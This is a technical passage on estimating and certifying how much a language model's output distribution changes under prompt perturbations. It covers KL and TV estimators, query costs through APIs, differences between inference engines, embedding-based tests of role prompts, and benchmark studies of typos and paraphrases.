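The same information helps with averages. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues) certifies a network's confidence from the distribution of its scores under noise. An average confidence of 0.6 could come from a network that always outputs 0.6, or from one that outputs 1 in 60% of runs and 0 in the rest. A certificate based only on the average must allow for the second network, so at a = σ it can guarantee at most 0.228. If the certificate uses the whole distribution, it can guarantee 0.6 for the first network.

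A median does not reflect rare, extreme outputs, so it would be a poor choice for the drug dose. A tester could certify a high quantile instead, but this needs more data. When a = σ, the altered 99th percentile is at most the original 99.956th percentile. The tester needs almost 16,000 runs to be 99.9% sure that at least one sampled score lies above that level.

Outputs with many parts, such as images or text, have no natural order and therefore no median. Kumar and Goldstein, in *Center Smoothing*, use a distance between outputs instead. Their method returns an output near the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs, and certifies how far this centre can move when the input changes. The user can choose a distance that suits the task, such as one based on the overlap between two outlines of a tumour. Any weakness in the distance also weakens the certificate.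 For written reports, for example, the distance might come from an embedding that places "benign" close to "malignant".

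## Estimating the divergence from a language model's outputs

A certificate based on Gaussian noise requires adding that noise to the input, which can't be done with a prompt made of words. A company that uses a language model through an API can usually only send the original and altered prompts and observe the answers. Let P and Q be the output distributions over n-token answers for the original and altered prompts, respectively. The problem is to estimate the divergence between P and Q using a limited number of queries.

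### What the tester can see

Price and colleagues study how many queries it takes to estimate the TV distance between two language models. Their results also cover robustness, because one model with two prompts is mathematically equivalent to two models. The number of queries depends mostly on what each query returns. In the table, ε is the permitted error, K is the largest number of tokens that can come next at any point, and σ is the relative standard deviation of the returned probabilities across repeated calls. The last column omits constant and logarithmic factors.

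| What a query returns | Queries needed for TV | n = 200, K = 20, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact next-token probabilities | n/ε² | 80,000 |
| Noisy next-token probabilities | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | 86,000 at σ = 0.019 |
| One sampled next token | n²K/ε² | 320 million |
| A whole answer | exponential in n, in the worst case | out of reach |

The first three rows assume that the tester can supply the beginning of an answer and ask how the model would continue it. Some APIs allow this and return probabilities too, while others return only the sampled token.

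Divergence is hard to estimate from whole answers alone because long answers almost never repeat. If each of 200 tokens could take two equally likely values, a tester would need about 2¹⁰⁰ answers before seeing one twice. Until then, the tester learns almost nothing about which answers are more probable. For strings of n binary symbols, even deciding whether two distributions are equal or clearly different takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples. Testers who see only whole answers therefore have to abandon TV over exact strings and compare something coarser.

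### Estimating KL one token at a time

The log-ratio of a text y, ln(P(y)/Q(y)), is a sum over its tokens, as it was over independent components, so

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[KL(Pₜ‖Qₜ)],

where Pₜ and Qₜ are the distributions of token t given the text so far, and the text so far comes from P.

TV doesn't split this way, because differences at separate tokens can cancel. With the 0.50 and 0.55 coins, heads followed by tails has nearly the same probability under both, 0.25 and 0.2475, so it adds almost nothing to the TV distance even though the coins differ on each toss. The sum of the average per-token distances is still an upper bound on the TV distance, by the same coupling argument as for independent components. But for 500 tokens, an average of 0.002 per token brings the bound to 1.

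The usual Monte Carlo estimator of KL draws M texts from P and averages their log-ratios. It is unbiased but can have high variance. For the photograph with P = (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and Q = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), a single draw contributes 0.134 for "cat", −0.511 for "dog" and 0 for "fox". The true KL is 0.030, and the standard deviation of one draw is 0.229, more than seven times as large. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take about 5,800 draws. KL can't be negative, but the estimate can be if a small sample contains a few too many dogs.

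Software for training language models often uses a correction that Schulman proposed in 2020, which adds Q(y)/P(y) − 1 to the log-ratio of each text y. The added term averages zero if Q gives no probability to texts that are impossible under P, and it makes every contribution non-negative. However, Q(y)/P(y) can be enormous for a text that is rare under P and common under Q. Such texts matter in a robustness test, an example being a dangerous answer that a rewording has made a thousand times as likely.

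Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use Rao–Blackwellization, an older statistical technique that replaces part of a random estimate with its exact average. Their estimator still samples whole texts from P, but at each position it computes the exact KL between the two next-token distributions, regardless of which token was sampled next, and adds up these values along the text.

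Suppose a model begins its report with "benign" or "malignant", each with probability one half, for both prompts. After "malignant", it recommends surgery with probability 0.9 for the original prompt and 0.8 for the altered one, and otherwise recommends another scan. After "benign", the probabilities are the same for both prompts. The plain estimator gives 0.118 for a report that ends in surgery, −0.693 for one that ends in another scan, and 0 for a benign one. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator gives 0.037 for every malignant report and 0 for every benign one. Both average 0.018, but the standard deviation of a single draw falls from 0.173 to 0.018. The remaining variation comes only from the first word, which determines whether the report reaches the point where the two prompts give different probabilities.

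Amini and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased and never negative, and that its variance is at most that of the plain estimator, provided both variances are finite. It takes little extra computation, since a model has to compute the full next-token distribution to sample from it. But the tester needs access to that full distribution for both prompts, whereas the plain estimator needs only the probabilities of the tokens that appeared.

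The main experiment started with a version of GPT-2 that writes film reviews and trained it further to write positive ones. It then estimated the KL divergence between the new model and the old over 512 prompts. The table gives the average estimate and its standard deviation.

| Estimator | 1 text | 5 texts | 10 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
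| Schulman's correction | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| The same, with its weight tuned | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

A drop from 0.16 to 0.11 roughly halves the variance, so the same precision takes about half as many texts. This is useful, but much smaller than the tenfold reduction in the toy example. Schulman's correction did worst because of negative reviews, which the old model wrote readily and the new one almost never writes. Its estimate was also too low, which Amini and colleagues attribute to numerical instability in computing the ratio. They also used their own method to estimate the KL penalty in training. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL, 76% came from runs that used it.

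### Estimating TV from probability ratios

A tester who has the token probabilities for both prompts can estimate TV by the sampling method described earlier, which averages max(0, 1 − Q(y)/P(y)) over texts drawn from P. In the photograph example, "cat" contributes 1 − 0.70/0.80 = 0.125 and the other labels contribute 0. Since "cat" has probability 0.80 under P, the average is 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.10. For a language model, the tester computes P(y) and Q(y) for each sampled text by multiplying its token probabilities under each prompt.

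Every term lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) texts are enough to put the estimate within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is 738 texts, regardless of the model or the length of the answers. Price and colleagues allow 3n queries per text, one pass to write it and two to score it, or about 443,000 queries in total for n = 200. They also prove that no method can improve on n/ε² by more than a constant factor. No comparable number exists for KL without further assumptions, because log-ratios have no upper limit.

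If the API returns only sampled tokens, the tester has to estimate each probability by sampling the next token many times and counting the results. Errors in the n estimates compound, so the number of repetitions at each position has to grow with n as well as with K. In the example, this takes on the order of nK = 4,000 repetitions at each of 200 positions, or 800,000 queries per text. With 1/ε² = 400 texts, the total is about 320 million queries.

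Keeping the dependence on ε that low requires two more ideas. The first is to draw half of the texts from each prompt and average |P(y) − Q(y)|/(P(y) + Q(y)). This average also has expected value TV, and it can't exceed 1 however bad the estimates of P(y) and Q(y) are. The second is to score most of the texts crudely and a few of them carefully. The two kinds of score are usually close for the same text, so a few texts are enough to measure the average error of the crude scores. The best earlier method needed about n³m/ε⁵ queries, where m is the size of the vocabulary, which would be about 4 × 10¹⁸ with Qwen's vocabulary. It is still not known whether the factor n² is necessary, since the proved lower bound grows only in proportion to n.

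Sampling takes many queries in practice too. On an artificial problem with a known answer, estimates from samples needed about 600 times as many queries as estimates from exact probabilities to reach a typical error of 0.05. With real text, unlikely tokens make sampling difficult. In a typical 500-token story from Qwen3-0.6B, the least likely token had a probability of about 0.0008, so a tester would need more than a thousand repetitions to expect to see it once. If it never appears, the estimated probability of the entire story is zero.

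### Why truncated sampling breaks KL but not TV

Truncated sampling can make KL infinite. If a model samples only from its 20 most likely tokens, a perturbation that moves one token from 20th place to 21st is enough. In the TV formula, a text with that token at that point contributes 1, the maximum for any text.

The estimate can be finite even when the true KL is infinite. If one text in twenty contains a token that the altered prompt rules out, a sample of ten texts will include no such text about 60% of the time, and the tester will get a finite number. Sampling more texts makes an infinite estimate more likely but doesn't make the estimate converge to a finite value.

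Price and colleagues also favour TV because it measures how well anyone could tell the distributions apart. If a fair coin decides which of two prompts the model receives, a person who sees one answer can guess the prompt correctly with probability at most (1 + TV)/2. They concede that KL doesn't level off as TV does, and that it suits training better because it is smooth and splits into a sum over tokens.

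### Two engines serving the same weights

An inference engine is the program that runs a trained model. Price and colleagues compared two widely used engines, vLLM and SGLang, both serving the same Qwen3-0.6B weights. Each engine generated 512 continuations of 500 tokens to the prompt "Tell me a story about a robot learning to paint", sampling from the 20 most likely tokens at temperature 1. Despite the identical weights, the estimated distance between the engines' output distributions was 0.586, which means that an ideal judge could identify the engine from a single story 79% of the time.

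Two effects produce this figure. In some stories, one engine chose a token outside the other's top 20, and these stories account for 0.29 of it. If such tokens were spread evenly, roughly one in every 1,500 tokens would be enough to produce the 0.29. In the other stories, the engines' probabilities differ only slightly. Their log-probabilities typically differed by 0.051 per token, which is a difference of about 5% in probability. If the differences are independent, over 500 tokens they add up to about 0.051 × √500 ≈ 1.1, so one engine typically gives a whole story about three times the probability the other does.

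Changing the truncation shifts the balance between the two effects:

| Tokens kept at each step | TV | Part from tokens that one engine rules out | Part from differing probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

Price and colleagues describe TV as robust to small differences in implementation, such as where the list of tokens is cut off. That is a fair description for a single token. Over 500 tokens, TV is robust only in the sense that it stays finite, since keeping 5 tokens in the list instead of 100 nearly doubles it.

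The distance also depended on the prompt, ranging across six prompts from 0.37 for a programming task to 0.59 for the story. The model's next-token distribution was more concentrated when it was writing code, and the engines differed less where the distribution was more concentrated.

The scoring method mattered about as much. Engines process requests in batches, and batch size can slightly change the arithmetic. When the team kept the same stories but rescored them in batches of 256 or 1,024 instead of 512, the estimate fell to 0.363 and 0.423, respectively. (Strictly, these are no longer TV distances, because the stories came from the original batches.) The engines' built-in function for scoring finished text was also unreliable. SGLang's version assigned zero probability to 37% of the stories SGLang had just generated. The team avoided this function by having each engine generate every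 story again, forcing each token to match the original and recording the probability the engine had computed for it.

Random noise in the probabilities similarly makes even two runs of one engine look different. Averaging repeated scores removes the noise. In another test, two settings turned out to use the same underlying code, and the estimated distance between them kept shrinking as the number of repetitions increased. The distance between two settings that really were different levelled off above zero.

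If a test of robustness to a reworded prompt runs the original prompt on one engine and the altered prompt on another, the measured TV could exceed 0.5 even if the rewording had no effect. The tester should use the same engine, batch size and truncation for both prompts, and first measure the distance between repeated runs of the original prompt. These distances compare exact strings, and nothing in the experiment suggests that one engine's stories were worse.

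### Comparing whole answers

Most users see only finished answers. Estimating TV from the frequencies of m answers to each prompt fails when the answers are long, for the same reason that Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2012) give for continuous outputs in *On the empirical estimation of integral probability metrics*. If no answer occurs in both samples, the event "the answer is in the first sample" has frequency 1 in the first sample and 0 in the second, so the estimated TV is 1, even if both samples came from the same prompt.

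Sorting answers into a few groups, for instance by meaning, solves the problem. With G groups and m answers to each prompt, the average error of the estimated TV is at most √(G/(2m)), however long the answers are. Keeping that error to 0.05 takes about 600 answers to each prompt with three groups, and 100,000 with 500 groups.

The alternative is to work with similarities between answers. MMD, the kernel-based metric mentioned earlier, has a particularly simple formula. If Y and Y′ are independent answers to the original prompt, Z and Z′ are independent answers to the altered one, and k scores the similarity of two answers, then

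MMD² = E[k(Y, Y′)] + E[k(Z, Z′)] − 2E[k(Y, Z)].

The tester replaces each average with the average over the sampled pairs. If the prompts have the same output distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

Rauba and colleagues instead compare two distributions of similarities. They embed each answer and compute the cosine similarity between pairs of answers to the original prompt, then between answers to the original prompt and answers to the perturbed one. They measure the effect of the perturbation by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions.

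Two finite lists of answers will differ somewhat even if the prompts have the same output distribution, so the method also includes a permutation test. The test pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups of equal size, recomputes the divergence and repeats. If 12 of 999 random splits give a divergence at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (1 + 12)/(1 + 999) = 0.013. If the prompts have the same output distribution, a p-value below 0.05 occurs at most 5% of the time. The test needs no new answers from the model, which are usually the main expense.

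Leaving out the similarities between pairs of altered answers means the test can miss a change in the distribution. Suppose a model recommends surgery in half of its answers to the original prompt and in all of its answers to the altered one. Two original answers agree half of the time, and so do an original and an altered answer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two lists of similarities is therefore close to zero, although the TV between the answer distributions is 0.5. With a similarity of 1 for the same recommendation and 0 for different ones, MMD² is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Running the test again with the prompts swapped would detect the change.

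### The study of assigned roles

In their main experiment, Rauba and colleagues put a role instruction, such as "Act as a doctor", before a medical question. Four of the roles were medical, and the other four were a comedian, a robot from the future, a child and a reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. None of the medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, but two of the non-medical roles had one on GPT-4 and three did on GPT-3.5. The seven smaller models showed no consistent pattern, and the researchers conclude that smaller models are less robust.

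The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, showed the same pattern as GPT-3.5, with no significant effect for any medical role and a significant effect for three of the others. Phi-3-mini showed no significant effect for any role, which could mean that it is very stable or that its answers vary too much for the test to detect an effect. Testing eight roles on nine models also means running 72 tests, and three or four of them would give p-values below 0.05 by chance if no role had any effect. The paper recommends dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests in such cases.

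A bigger problem is that the findings depend on the embedding. In the table, the ada-002 column shows the GPT-3.5 results from the main experiment, and the other columns show the same analysis repeated with different embedding models. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Role | ada-002 | Jasper | Stella | Kalm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.21 | 0.07* | 0.07* | 0.03* |
| Medical supervisor | 0.17 | 0.09* | 0.08* | 0.05* |
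| Robot from the future | 0.26* | 0.04* | 0.04* | 0.05* |
| Comedian | 0.24 | 0.36* | 0.31* | 0.23* |
| Child | 0.33* | 0.48* | 0.41* | 0.35* |

With any of the three other embeddings, all eight roles had a significant effect, including the medical ones. The claim that GPT-3.5's answers stay the same when it plays a doctor therefore holds for only one of the four embeddings. The choice of distance also affects how many roles have a significant effect. In a further comparison, two of the eight roles had significant effects under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, three under Wasserstein, and all eight under three versions of the energy distance, which is related to MMD. The paper calls these decisions fairly consistent, which overstates their agreement. The ranking of roles is more consistent across embeddings, since the comedian and the child had the largest effects under all three alternatives.

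The table also shows why a raw Jensen–Shannon value can't be used as the ε in a definition of robustness. With ada-002, a value of 0.24 was compatible with no effect, while with Kalm a value of 0.03 was not.

### How many answers MMD and Wasserstein need

Embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which affects estimates of the Wasserstein distance much more than estimates of MMD. Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012) prove that with m samples from each distribution and a bounded kernel, the error of an MMD estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√m in any number of dimensions. Their bound on the Wasserstein error shrinks only in proportion to m^(−1/d) in d > 2 dimensions. Halving the error takes 4 times as many samples for MMD, but halving the Wasserstein bound takes 2^d times as many, which is 1,024 for ten dimensions and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. They warn that their rates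 may not be the best possible, but in their simulations the Wasserstein estimates did improve more slowly as the dimension rose, and the MMD estimates hardly changed.

MMD can be an insensitive test despite its fast rate, as one of those simulations shows. It compares two Gaussians with variance 2 in every coordinate and means that differ by 1 in every coordinate, using a Gaussian kernel of width 1. In 25 dimensions the two are easy to tell apart, with a TV distance of 0.92. But the true MMD is only about 0.00006, because two points in 25 dimensions are nearly always so far apart that a kernel this narrow is close to zero. An estimate from 400 samples of each would be near 0.07, nearly all of it from comparing each sample with itself. The estimation error is therefore small in absolute terms but about a thousand times larger than the true MMD.

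With a kernel of width 10, the typical distance between two samples, the true MMD is 0.37, and a few hundred samples would be enough to detect the difference easily. A tester who uses MMD should therefore match the kernel's width to the typical distance between answers. However, Price and colleagues note that an MMD test for checking which model an API serves later proved less effective when the provider made a subtle substitution, such as running the same model at lower numerical precision.

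Rauba and colleagues reduce every pair of answers to one similarity score. This avoids the dimension problem for Wasserstein too, because the scores are one-dimensional, but it discards any information about the answers that the scores don't capture.

### "No difference detected" and "the difference is small"

A high p-value may mean only that the sample was too small to detect a change. Suppose a model answers "yes" half of the time and perturbing the prompt raises this to 60%, a TV distance of 0.1. With 20 answers to each prompt, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the change only about one time in ten. Detecting it 80% of the time requires about 385 answers to each prompt.

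Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't show that the two distributions are identical, only that the similarity scores reveal no shift. In their experiment with longer prompts, for example, no role had a significant effect once the prompt reached 800 tokens, not even the comedian. The role may really have had less effect on the output, or the test may have become less able to detect one, and we can't tell which from the p-values.

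To show that a difference is small, a tester needs an upper confidence limit on the distance, which the ratio estimator for TV provides. If 738 texts give an estimate of 0.03, the true TV is at most 0.08 with 95% confidence, and the model meets a tolerance of 0.1 for that pair of prompts. An upper limit on MMD doesn't give an upper limit on TV. For a Gaussian kernel, TV is at least half the MMD, so a large MMD implies a large TV, but TV can also be large when the MMD is small.

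Another safeguard is to check that the test detects changes that ought to affect the output. In a second experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked models about a patient's risk of heart disease and altered either an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's name, or a relevant one, such as the cholesterol level. If a test can't detect the effect of changing the cholesterol level, its failure to detect an effect of changing the name doesn't show that the model is robust to that change.

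Increases in rare outputs are the hardest to rule out. If none of ten thousand sampled answers to the altered prompt is dangerous, we can conclude with 95% confidence that such answers occur less than about three times in ten thousand. If the original rate was one in a million, it could still have risen about three-hundredfold. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million answers with no dangerous ones among them. The usual KL and TV estimators, which sample answers to the original prompt and score them under the altered one, work even less well here because the sample would hardly ever include a dangerous answer.

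### From tested rewordings to all of them

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on standard benchmarks after adding typos, extra characters, irrelevant context or paraphrases. Reviewers judged that 99.8% of the altered questions they checked kept all the crucial information. Word-level changes included typos and split words. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful kind of word-level change lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, both models from 2025. A single kind of perturbation changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

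The rise in the error rate can't exceed the TV distance, so a fall of 9.3 points in accuracy means that, apart from sampling error, the average TV distance between answers to the clean and altered questions is at least 0.093. A small fall in accuracy doesn't imply a small TV distance, however. Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 0.4 points, but that could also happen if many questions went from right to wrong and nearly as many went from wrong to right. Romanou and colleagues therefore also measure how often a model's answer to one question switches between right and wrong across its variants. This switching accounts for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. They ran each variant only once, so some of the switching may come from random sampling rather than the wording, and they therefore treat the figure as an upper bound.

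Testing a list of perturbations gives only a lower bound on the worst case, as does attacking an image classifier. A prompt of 100 letters has 2,500 variants with one letter replaced and about 3.1 million with two. At 738 texts per variant, estimating TV for all of them would take more than two billion texts, even without counting paraphrases. But if the tester fixes a list of 100 variants in advance, having 95% confidence in all the estimates at once only raises the number of texts per variant from 738 to about 1,660.

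Random testing supports a weaker claim about untested variants. If 100 rewordings drawn at random from a generator all stay within the tolerance, then with 95% confidence fewer than 3% of that generator's rewordings exceed it, ignoring errors in the individual estimates. That may be good enough for ordinary users who make typos. An attacker will look for rewordings that exceed the tolerance, and may use some that the generator would never produce. A guarantee against every possible change requires a proof, like those obtained for images by adding noise. Lee and colleagues' certificates provide one when an attacker can replace only a limited number of components, but an unrestricted paraphrase can replace every word in the prompt.
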